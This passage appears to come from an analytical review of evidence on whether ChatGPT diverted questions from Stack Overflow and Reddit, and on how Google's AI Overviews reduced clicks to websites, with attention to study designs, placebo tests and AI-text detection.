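### Which posts disappeared

Users label each question with tags, such as the name of a programming language. Across 69 tags, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the steepest declines for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript. Languages with more projects on GitHub tended to fall further (a correlation of −0.45). Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running AI and other heavy computation on graphics cards, rose slightly, though not significantly. Burtch and colleagues similarly found that questions fell most on self-contained coding topics, and much less on topics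 such as Docker and Amazon Web Services, where the answer often depends on the asker's own systems.

The larger fall in questions about popular programming languages is probably the best evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the decline, because there was far more public code in those languages to train it on. A change in the site's rules would have affected every language. Popular languages also have the fullest archive of old answers, which reduces the need for new questions, but that archive grows gradually and would not cause a sudden drop.

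ChatGPT reduced good and bad posts by similar proportions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues scored each post by its votes five weeks after it appeared, and the shares of posts with positive, neutral and negative scores hardly changed.

The two research groups disagree about who stopped posting. Relative to the comparison sites, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' estimates imply the following falls:

| Author's earlier posts | Fall in posts |
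|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Burtch and colleagues found instead that the accounts asking questions became older on average, and concluded that newer users had left. The findings may conflict partly because one group counted earlier posts and the other counted days since registration. Newcomers may also have kept arriving with a first question but come back less often. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues that is consistent with this. It covers seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by almost half, while committed regulars hardly changed.

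### A comparison with the year before

Burtch and colleagues estimated the fall in questions by comparing Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. In a later presentation, they put the average fall in daily questions at about 15%.

ChatGPT cannot have affected Stack Overflow a year before its launch, so this comparison group is free of spillovers. The design also removes seasonal swings and any decline that continues at a steady pace. But its estimate would also include the effect of anything else that was new that winter, such as the job cuts at large technology companies. Comparing Stack Overflow with other sites removes shocks that affect all technical forums alike, but those forums may also have lost posts to ChatGPT. Because the two designs are vulnerable to different biases, their rough agreement is stronger evidence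 than either estimate alone.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Data end | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers | Four other sites | May 2023 | 15% on average, 25% by late April |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions | Four other sites | May 2023 | 10% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions on 50 popular topics | Same topics a year earlier | March 2023 | About 15% on average |
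| Burtch and colleagues | Daily visits | Weighted mix of popular websites | March 2023 | 12% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit developer communities | Same communities a year earlier | March 2023 | None detected |

The larger fall in questions in Burtch and colleagues' data is unsurprising, since they chose popular topics, which lost the most.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the lack of a fall on Reddit to its stronger social ties, which are harder for a chatbot to replace than technical answers. Ibrahim and Zaki's null result for Reddit's advice communities fits this view. But developer communities on Reddit also carry news and opinion, and growth in those posts could hide a fall in technical questions.

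Two other studies found fewer questions. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated a fall of 2.6% in an early version of the working paper and 14% on average in a later one. Because the estimate grew fivefold between versions, it deserves less weight than a stable one. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) lists *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking in Online Communities* (Quinn and Gutt, 2025) among the studies that found declines. It notes that this research mostly covers programming, so it provides little evidence about forums on other subjects.

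### Rival explanations

Stack Overflow was shrinking well before ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, which draws on Stack Overflow's public database, gives 1.86 million questions for 2020 and 1.34 million for 2022, a fall of about 15% a year. A comparison with other sites removes this decline only if those sites were shrinking at the same rate. The preprint's separate trend for each site adjusts for a steady difference in rates, as does the comparison with the year before. Neither would separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline that accelerated in December 2022 for an unrelated reason.

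Strict moderation cannot explain the sudden fall in Stack Overflow activity after ChatGPT's launch, because the site was strictly moderated for years while it still received over a million questions a year. Volunteers close questions that they consider unclear or already answered. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Comparing activity before and after the launch removes any constant effect of moderation. But strict moderation may well have increased diversion and made the fall larger, since people who expect a rebuff have more reason to ask a chatbot.

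Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's launch. Comparing Stack Overflow with other sites does not separate the ban's effect from ChatGPT's, because the two events almost coincide. The ban would directly reduce the number of answers, but it could affect the number of questions only by changing how useful the site was to askers.

Ma and colleagues studied that second effect on other Stack Exchange sites, where bans came at different times. They matched 15 communities that banned AI-written answers with 85 that did not. After a ban, questions rose by 13% on average, and the rise came entirely from communities outside science and technology. An estimator designed for staggered bans gave a smaller overall rise of 7%, which was not statistically significant. For science and technology communities, the main estimate has a 95% range of about −9% to +24%, so a modest fall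 is still possible.

Stack Overflow was not in the matched sample, whose largest community received about 525 questions in its busiest week. Ma and colleagues report that Wang and Zheng (2024) found that both questions and answers fell after the ban in data dominated by Stack Overflow. The ban may therefore explain part of the decline there. Because Stack Overflow imposed the ban in response to ChatGPT, an estimate of ChatGPT's total effect on the site should include the ban's effects, but an estimate of how many people asked ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow should exclude them.

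**The moderators' strike.** Many moderators went on strike in June 2023 over how far they could remove suspected AI posts, and the strike ended on 2 August. The data in the table above end before the strike began, so it cannot have affected those estimates. *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg) rightly treats it as a complication for the longer series. But the number of questions kept falling for years afterwards, and the strike could explain that only if it drove volunteers away for good.

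**Migration to other forums.** According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, programmers began around 2020 to join groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions felt easier. The four-site comparison accounts for this migration only if users of the other sites left at the same pace. A gradual move would appear in the trend before ChatGPT's launch, though, and Reddit's developer communities did not gain noticeably when Stack Overflow lost questions. Few researchers can count the questions asked in private chat groups, so the evidence on migration there is incomplete.

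Stack Overflow's public database leaves out deleted posts. Older months have had longer to lose posts, so counting today makes any decline look smaller than it was. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 questions for December 2025, based on an early count. By August 2026, PPC Land's figure for the same month was 3,314, 14% fewer. Deletion could produce a false decline only if Stack Overflow began to remove new questions much faster than before. Comparing Stack Overflow with sites that delete posts at a similar rate would remove this bias, but deletion rates probably differ between sites.

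### Question counts up to 2026

| Year | Questions | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

If questions had kept falling by 15% a year after 2022, Stack Overflow would have received about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. PPC Land counted 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

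The count of new questions for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August, but Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gave only 1,304 about a week later. The apparent recovery from 1,076 questions in June is therefore partly an artefact, because June's questions had a month longer to disappear from the count. By late October the monthly count was below 1,000, according to *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog that cites the public database.

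Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 92% from 2022 to 2025. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of surveyed developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If these users had previously asked as many questions per person as everyone else, and all of them had stopped asking by 2025, questions would have fallen by 79%. Applying the earlier decline of 15% a year to everyone else brings the fall to 87%. The calculation is rough, because the survey is not a random sample and the heaviest askers may have adopted AI first, but it suggests that people who did not use AI may have stopped asking too, perhaps because fewer people were there to answer.

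### Easy questions and people who answer

The evidence for a loss of easy questions comes mainly from *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), which covers about six million posts and compares those from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch with those from the same months a year earlier. The average length of a question was stable before the launch, then grew from about 39 lines to 43.5 in the six months after it. Code examples also grew longer.

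The loss of short questions to ChatGPT could account for the whole increase in average question length, even if nobody asked more long questions. For example, if half of 100 questions have 20 lines and half have 58, the average is 39. If people then take 19 of the short questions to ChatGPT instead, the average for the remaining 81 is about 43.5.

The study also trained a program to rate difficulty, using 2,360 practice problems that a coding website had labelled easy, medium or hard. When the researchers applied it to Stack Overflow, the predicted share of medium questions rose and that of easy ones fell, with no clear change for hard ones. This shift is plausible, but the ratings call for some caution because practice problems differ from the ones people bring to a forum. The program's high test accuracy may also overstate how well it works, because each problem appeared in four programming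 languages and versions of the same problem could have been in both the training and the test data.

Stack Overflow also seems to have lost people who answer questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that total posts fell by 15% but questions by only 10%, which implies that answers fell by roughly 19% and answers per question by about 10%. Among users with more than ten earlier posts, answers fell further than questions. Burtch and colleagues found that answers became more likely to receive more downvotes than upvotes, but this effect vanished when they compared each user only with themselves, so the likely cause is a change in who was answering.

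A later study also found contributors withdrawing from Stack Overflow. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months, and that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Tracking people on one site does not show whether AI was the reason they left.

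Each loss can worsen the other. When easy questions disappear, experts have fewer chances to earn reputation by answering, and when experts leave, askers have less reason to return. Ma and colleagues' study of bans offers some evidence on the second link. Outside science and technology, the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 6.7 percentage points after a ban, from about 20%, yet the number of questions rose. Askers evidently put up with slower answers for at least a few months, perhaps because they preferred human ones. This makes it more likely that Stack Overflow's early losses came from people taking questions to ChatGPT than from people giving up on slow replies. But Wang and Zheng attributed part of the fall in questions on the sites they studied to the fall in answers, so the matter is not settled.

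### Diversion and total help-seeking

Diversion is the most plausible explanation for much of the fall in the first six months. The decline began soon after ChatGPT launched, was steepest in the areas where it had the most training data, and came with a shift away from short and easy questions. An average loss of 10% is about 2,500 questions a week at the 2022 level.

That number is the forum's net change, so it understates diversion if ChatGPT also sent some questions to the forum. Hermes reports that 16% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey now visit only to check what an AI told them. This is a small sign of complementarity, since people rarely post a question when checking an answer. The net change overstates diversion if some people stopped asking because the experts had left, and didn't take their questions anywhere else.

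Surveys of individuals also do not establish how much activity ChatGPT diverted from Stack Overflow. Using data from Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than similar developers who did not use it. But Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so the survey missed many people who had already left.

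The forum's records also cannot show whether programmers now seek more help in total. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* puts the number of active users at more than six million, and in 2022 the site received fewer than one question for every four of them. If each of those users now asked an assistant one coding question a month, they would ask more than 72 million a year, over fifty times the number posted on the forum in 2022. Many of those questions might not represent new use, because most people came to Stack Overflow to read old answers, and a question to an assistant may replace a search that was never included in the question count. To measure market expansion, a researcher would need a counterfactual and records of searching and reading as well as asking.

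## Trends that predate the launch and the evidence from Reddit

People use Reddit to ask about debts, leases, symptoms and broken computers, all of which ChatGPT could discuss when it launched. If ChatGPT diverted questions from forums in general, and not just from Stack Overflow, Reddit's advice communities should have lost posts too. Ibrahim and Zaki found no such loss, and they argue that studies reporting one may have mistaken older trends for an effect of AI.

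The study's 26 informational communities include r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/techsupport, where a good reply is a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis. The 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, cover a similar range of sizes, but their members mostly post projects and photos. The study follows 29 support communities, where people want sympathy from another person, and six curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions for fun. The researchers assigned communities to groups before computing any outcome, so they could not choose the groupings to suit a result.

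The researchers compared December 2021 to May 2022 with December 2022 to May 2023 and left out the six months in between. The second period ends just before June 2023, when many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for access to its data.

### Placebo launch dates

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had launched on each of them. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so any effect these runs report comes from noise or from groups that were already growing at different rates. All figures are relative to the hobby communities:

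| Communities | Estimate at ChatGPT's launch | Average at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Support | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −25% to −10% |

The curiosity communities had been losing about 18% a year for at least five years before ChatGPT launched, so their fall afterwards is not strong evidence of diversion. The estimated fall has a p-value of 0.002, but that tests it against zero, when the sensible benchmark was the earlier trend. All 66 placebo estimates were also negative. This does not prove that ChatGPT had no effect on these communities. The researchers estimate that the design could detect a departure from the trend only if it was about 9% or more, so a further loss of 5% would have gone unnoticed.

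Ibrahim and Zaki say that every group's estimate matches its earlier trend, but this is less convincing for the support communities. They had gained 11% a year on average and then lost 1.8%. Subtracting the average trend would turn that into a fall of about 11%. Subtracting it is probably a mistake because the trend was so unsteady. Still, we can't tell from the data whether ChatGPT diverted people who wanted support.

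The estimate for the informational communities is the most credible because their placebo average is close to zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. Repeating the analysis without any one community gives a rise of between 4% and 7%.

### How the study can exclude a 3.4% decline

Before estimating anything, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their design could reliably detect only declines of about 14% or more, yet they then ruled out any decline larger than 3.4%.

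"Reliably" here means that the study would reach a statistically significant result 80% of the time. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that bad luck does not too often pull the estimate back. The confidence interval extends only 1.96 standard errors from whatever estimate the study obtains. In log points, which are close to percentages when small, the estimate was 0.050 and the standard error 0.043:

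lower limit = 0.050 − 1.96 × 0.043 = −0.034

The actual standard error was also somewhat smaller than the 14% figure implied, so the study could reliably detect a decline of about 11%.

The lower limit is this close to zero mainly because the estimate happened to be positive. If the estimate had been zero, the same standard error would have excluded only declines larger than 8%. The study could easily have missed a true decline of 5%. But it would very rarely produce an estimate of a 5.1% rise if the true effect were an 8.3% decline, since the two are more than three standard errors apart.

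The interval reflects differences between communities, but not a shock that moved all the informational communities together that winter. The largest rise at any placebo date, a rough guide to how large such shocks can be, was 10%. If a similar rise coincided with the launch, ChatGPT's true effect was a fall of about 4%. For the true effect to be a fall of 8.3%, the coincidental rise would have to be about 15%. Neighbouring placebo dates share most of their months, so the 66 dates amount to only about five separate years. The 3.4% limit is therefore a little too tight, but a fall of 8% still looks unlikely and a fall of 25% can safely be dismissed.

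Placebo dates cannot reveal spillovers from ChatGPT because they fall before its launch. The hobby group includes r/Cooking and r/suggestmeabook, and people can ask ChatGPT for recipes and book recommendations. If ChatGPT reduced hobby posts by 5%, the estimated rise in informational posts would disappear (1.051 × 0.95 = 0.998), and the largest decline within the interval would grow from 3.4% to 8.2%. An average loss that large is unlikely in communities devoted mainly to projects and photos, but a smaller one is plausible.

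### AI-written posts in the counts

Any count of posts made since ChatGPT's launch can stay steady and hide a loss if people leave and AI-written posts replace theirs. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that Stack Overflow users who had mainly asked questions before ChatGPT later posted fewer questions but more answers, and that their answers came to resemble AI-written ones. A count of answers would therefore understate how far people had stopped writing their own.

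AI-text detectors make too many mistakes for a simple correction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, found that the share of Reddit comments flagged as AI rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in July 2024. Their detector wrongly flagged 1.70% of human-written Reddit text in tests, so most of the 2.45% could be false alarms. Estimates also depend on the cutoff for calling a text AI-written. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, counted a comment only if their detector put the probability at 99% or more, and lowering the cutoff to 95% doubled their estimate.

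Researchers can measure how often AI detectors raise false alarms by running them on old text, since almost none of it came from AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with web pages from before 2022 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, and let the error rate vary with language, type of site and length of text. One of their detectors raised fewer false alarms than another on government and university sites but more on commercial ones, so a single correction for all sites would be wrong for many of them. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026, but that figure should not be applied to Reddit.

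Ibrahim and Zaki used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that gives higher scores to text that is unusually predictable to a small language model, as AI text tends to be. They averaged the scores in each community rather than labelling individual posts, then compared the change in informational communities with the change in hobby communities from 2021–22 to 2024–25. If the detector always scores some writers too high, this bias cancels out.

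Across 274,411 posts, the average score fell by 0.102 in informational communities and by 0.155 in hobby communities, a difference of 0.053. To convert this into a share of posts, the researchers had four AI models write posts to match 300 real ones. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.48 higher than human posts:

extra AI share = 0.053 ÷ 2.48 = 2.1%

The hardest model to detect, GLM-5.2, scored only 1.56 higher, which gives 3.4%. AI's share of posts therefore seems to have grown by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones.

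The researchers compare this with a threshold of 5.1 points, at which they could no longer rule out a fall of 8.3% in human posts, the smallest decline that earlier work had reported for Reddit. At the bottom of the confidence interval, posts are at 96.6% of their counterfactual level. If 5.1% of those posts came from AI, human posts would be at 0.966 × 0.949 = 0.917 of that level, a fall of 8.3%. For the best estimate to be a fall of 8.3%, the extra AI share would have to be nearly 13 points.

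The check makes a large hidden loss unlikely, but it is imprecise. With GPT-4o as the reference model, the 95% interval for the extra AI share has an upper limit of 4.1 points, but with the other three models the limit is between 5.4 and 6.5 points, above the threshold. Scores fell in both groups, so something other than AI was also changing them. The detector could not score posts shorter than 200 characters, and the researchers calibrated it on posts written entirely by AI, not on human drafts that AI had polished.

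The timing is also a weakness. The researchers expected AI text to be more common in 2024–25 than in early 2023, the period of their main estimate. But La Cava and colleagues ran the same detector on comments and found the highest concentration of AI text in the months right after ChatGPT's release. Early AI text may have been easier to detect, but a low share in 2024–25 still does not guarantee a low share in early 2023.

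Detection is much weaker for comments, which contain the answers. Given one AI comment and one human comment, Fast-DetectGPT scored the AI comment higher 79% of the time if GPT-4o wrote it, but only 55% to 66% of the time for the other three models. Guessing would achieve 50%. A second detector, Binoculars, reached 94% for GPT-4o and 85% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but was still too weak on the other two models. With Fast-DetectGPT, the measured AI share of comments in informational communities fell by 5.7 points relative to hobby communities. With Binoculars, it changed by less than one point. Neither result suggests that AI took over the answers, but both detectors could have missed a rise in answers from the less detectable models.

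AI text on Reddit may have become more common since then. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reports data for April to June 2026 from Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors. Pangram classed 13% of Reddit posts over 250 words and 3% of shorter ones as fully AI-written. The sample covers only posts that users of Pangram's browser extension saw. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that AI text was far more common in the posts that open Reddit threads than in comments. Ibrahim and Zaki counted opening posts, so a similar study of 2026 would need a much larger correction.

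### An 8.3% fall in other advice communities

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the 8.3% from a result in Gao and Hahn (2025). *The Impact of ChatGPT on People’s Engagement with Online Advice Communities* compared 17 Reddit communities with the same communities a year earlier and found a fall of 0.227 posts a day per 10,000 members. An earlier summary of the project by the National University of Singapore covered 20 communities and reported significant falls in both posts and comments.

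Posts per member can fall even if the number of posts does not. If a community grows from 100,000 to 109,000 members and the number of posts stays the same, posts per member fall by 8.3%. This can happen on Reddit because people who lose interest in a community often remain members.

Ibrahim and Zaki object that a comparison with the year before does not control for long-running trends. That is true if a researcher compares one year's level with the next, but less true of the version that Burtch and colleagues used for Stack Overflow, which compares changes instead and so removes a steady trend.

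The two studies also cover different kinds of community. Gao and Hahn's definition of advice includes relationships, while Ibrahim and Zaki put r/relationship_advice in their support group, where their results are inconclusive. Both results could be right. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, studied Reddit communities for the SAT, an American college admission test. Requests for explanations did not drop at ChatGPT's launch, and questions about study strategy grew faster afterwards. That study had no comparison group, so its results are weaker evidence than Ibrahim and Zaki's.

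### Whether drift explains the disagreement

Ibrahim and Zaki make the wider claim that drift between groups is enough on its own to explain why published estimates disagree, because it was as large as every published effect. The drift was that large only if all their groups are included. Among informational communities, the most similar to Stack Overflow, the largest placebo fall was 12%. Drift of that size could produce Gao and Hahn's 8.3%, but not the declines of 14% and 25% reported for Stack Overflow. The larger drifts come from the curiosity communities, or from comparing them with the support communities, and no Stack Overflow study made either comparison.

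Ibrahim and Zaki also say that no earlier study used a comparison group from the same months that AI could not easily replace. This is unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose comparison forums where ChatGPT was restricted or bad at the subject. Gradual drift would also produce a smaller loss than the one they measured. Even at the curiosity communities' rate of 18% a year, it would produce a loss of only about 9% in six months, whereas Stack Overflow lost 25% relative to the other sites in five. Ibrahim and Zaki's better objection is that a comparison between websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow, such as its ban on AI-written answers.

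The null result on Reddit therefore does not disprove the decline on Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki accept that the two platforms may differ, partly because Stack Overflow has stricter rules. But their result makes it risky to assume that other forums declined as much.

### The 24% rise in 2024–25

Over a longer period, from 2021–22 to 2024–25, posts in informational communities *rose* by 24% relative to hobby communities. The figure leaves out use of assistants, so even if ChatGPT caused the whole rise, that would show complementarity rather than market expansion, in which AI prompts people to ask more questions everywhere. The figure is also relative, so a decline in hobby posts would raise it too.

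There are good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT caused the informational communities' rise relative to the hobby communities. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI Overviews that May, and both may have changed how many people reached Reddit through search. The informational communities' lead peaked in early 2024 and then shrank through 2025, even though more people were using AI by then. Some of the rise may also come from a trend that began before ChatGPT's launch. The only placebo test possible over so long a period showed a rise of about 10%, and subtracting that rise leaves 13%.

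The 24% rise in posts helps limit how large a hidden loss could be. If ChatGPT had reduced posts by 8.3%, everything else would have had to raise them by 35% (1.24 ÷ 0.917). Extra AI-written posts account for only 2 to 3 points of that, so most of the rest would have to come from search traffic or drift.

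## Clicks lost per search and traffic lost overall

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page, can answer a question before anyone clicks a link. The number of visits that Google sends to other websites is the product of two terms:

clicks = number of searches × clicks per search

If people read a summary instead of opening a page, clicks per search fall (diversion). If summaries make searching more useful, people may search more (market expansion). When clicks per search fall by 15%, searches have to rise by about 18% to keep total clicks constant (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

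The split is imperfect. Suppose that 100 searches lead to 60 clicks, and that summaries then prompt 20 extra searches that lead to no clicks. Clicks per search fall from 0.6 to 0.5, although no website has lost a visitor. Taking a question to ChatGPT instead of Google is diversion, but it lowers the number of searches. A researcher therefore needs to measure both the number of searches and the clicks per search, for comparable people with and without summaries.

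### An experiment that hides the summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) made this comparison by random assignment. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they installed an extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, for every search.

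The extension could tell which searches would have shown a summary, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. Searches that trigger no summary serve as a placebo group, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The April draft reports these averages for organic clicks, meaning clicks to outside websites on anything but an advertisement:

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
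|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where a summary is triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click, where a summary is triggered | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, other searches | 50% | 47% |

Summaries reduced clicks on affected searches by 38%. This is a net figure, since the 0.38 includes clicks on sources cited in the summaries. Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8% in their June revision. The small gap on the placebo searches is not statistically significant, but it may mean that the people who saw no summaries were slightly more likely to click anyway. Adjusting for this gap lowers the 38% to about 35%. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomised experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

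More than 80% of the summaries appeared at the very top of the page, and they accounted for almost all of the effect. They cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, and the first ordinary result lost about half of its clicks. Summaries lower down had no detectable effect. But Google chooses the position, so we can't conclude that moving a summary down the page would restore the clicks. According to PPC Land, the June revision found a clear effect on searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The estimates for searches to reach a particular site or buy something were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

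Clicks on advertisements did not change, but they were so rare (0.02 per search) that the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Reported satisfaction did not change either, with both groups giving Google an average of 4.0 out of 5. Over 95% of people in each group had noticed no change to the page or were unsure. *No Cure Without Evidence* (Radsch, 2026) concludes that the summaries give users nothing. That goes a little too far, because someone who saves a few seconds on some searches may not change their overall rating of Google. A large benefit is unlikely, though, since the groups also gave the same ratings for how easy it was to find information.

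The AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything inflates the 0.36. But they treat this result as exploratory because many participants removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. If the people who left most wanted to visit websites, the comparison exaggerates the effect of AI Mode.

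### From 38% per search to 15% overall

The 38% applies only to searches that show a summary, which were 42% of the total. Taking 0.65 as the rate for other searches in both groups, the average number of clicks per search is:

without summaries: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.65 = 0.633

with summaries: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.65 = 0.537

Total clicks therefore fall by 15% if the number of searches stays the same. The groups' raw averages over all searches, 0.64 and 0.52, give a fall of 19%, but that figure includes the difference between the groups on searches that had no summary to hide.

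The overall loss grows as summaries become more common:

| Share of searches with a summary | Clicks per search | Fall in total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.60 | 6% |
| 42% | 0.54 | 15% |
| 60% | 0.49 | 22% |
| 80% | 0.43 | 30% |
| 100% | 0.38 | 38% |

Summaries have spread quickly. Liu cites an estimate by the traffic-data company Similarweb that they appeared on 43% of American searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Search Engine Journal reports that the share of brand-name keywords with a summary rose from 61% in July to 73% in September, based on data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. The Ahrefs figures count keywords rather than searches, so they can't be compared directly with the table.

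The lower rows of the table also assume that each additional summary diverts as many clicks as the existing ones do, which is doubtful. People who type a brand name often want that company's site and may click through to it regardless of what the summary contains. If so, a rise from 42% to 80% would divert fewer clicks from websites than the table implies.

### Whether people searched more

Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, but the estimate is imprecise. The control group averaged 98 searches per person over the two weeks. People without summaries made 5 fewer, with a standard error of 8.6, so the 95% range runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more. Summaries could therefore have reduced searching by up to 11% or increased it by up to 29%. That range includes the 18% increase that would cancel out the loss of clicks.

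Total clicks per person are more informative because they reflect both terms. On searches that trigger a summary, people in the control group, who saw summaries, made 16 clicks in two weeks, and people without summaries made 7.6 more. Summaries therefore reduced clicks by 32%, with a 95% range of roughly 18% to 42%. Clicks from any extra searches that summaries prompted would have narrowed this gap, so market expansion did not make up for diversion on these searches, at least within two weeks.

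Adding the clicks from all other searches gives totals of 51 with summaries and 60 without, a 15% fall that matches the calculation above. This overall estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of about 4.4 clicks if the estimates for the two kinds of search are independent, and larger if the same people click a lot on both. The 95% range for the fall therefore reaches zero or comes very close to it.

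### What two weeks with hidden summaries cannot show

The experiment changed the results page for a few hundred people and left the rest of the web as it was. It measures what happens when one person loses the summaries, which may differ from what would have happened if Google had never introduced them.

People who have spent a year reading summaries may need more than two weeks to start clicking again. If so, the experiment understates the diversion. They may also learn over months that Google can now answer questions they would never have typed before, and the experiment would miss that expansion. The experiment also leaves out phones, where the loss could well be larger because a summary may fill the whole screen, as Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out.

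Publishers had no reason to respond to an experiment this small. Over several years, a publisher that loses visitors may produce less, charge readers or withhold its material from Google's summaries. Few have withheld their material so far. On 31 August 2026, Google let every website leave AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search. Liu found that a week later, AI Overviews still cited over 99.5% of the sites with enough records to check, including those that block AI companies from collecting their pages.

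Publishers may stay in the summaries even if they are unhappy with them, because a site that leaves on its own gives up the clicks from its citations while Google can still answer the question from other sources. Those citations are worth more to some sites than to others. In the experiment they produced about 8% of all clicks, but one site that opted out estimated that Google's AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

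Summaries may also stop people from leaving Google for chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. If Google without summaries would gradually have lost many searches to ChatGPT, websites would have lost those clicks anyway, and the experiment overstates the long-run damage from summaries. Participants in both of its main groups could use chatbots freely, but they had only two weeks to change their main search tool, and the recruitment rules excluded people who had already done so.

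### Pew's browsing records

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), an observational study from the Pew Research Center, followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

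These rates are much lower than the experiment's, partly because Pew counted visits to results pages and looked only at each person's next step. The relative gap is similar, at 47%. But Google adds summaries to some kinds of search and not others, so the gap may partly reflect what people were looking for. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and grammar of each query and for differences between users. They rightly make no causal claim, because two queries with the same length and grammar can differ greatly in how much reading they require.

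The experiment offers a check on this problem. When summaries were hidden, searches that would have shown one averaged 0.61 clicks, nearly as many as the 0.66 for other searches. Comparing pages with and without a summary, as Pew did, would have given a fall of 40% in the experiment's sample (0.38 clicks against 0.63), close to the experimental result.

The same shortcut could mislead for news sites. Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, a marketing company's analysis of browsing data from February to June 2026, found that Google mostly adds summaries to news-related searches that seldom lead to a publisher anyway. For example, summaries appeared on 59% of weather searches, and only 13% of weather searches led to a publisher. Comparing searches with and without summaries would therefore show a gap in clicks to publishers even if the summaries diverted nobody.

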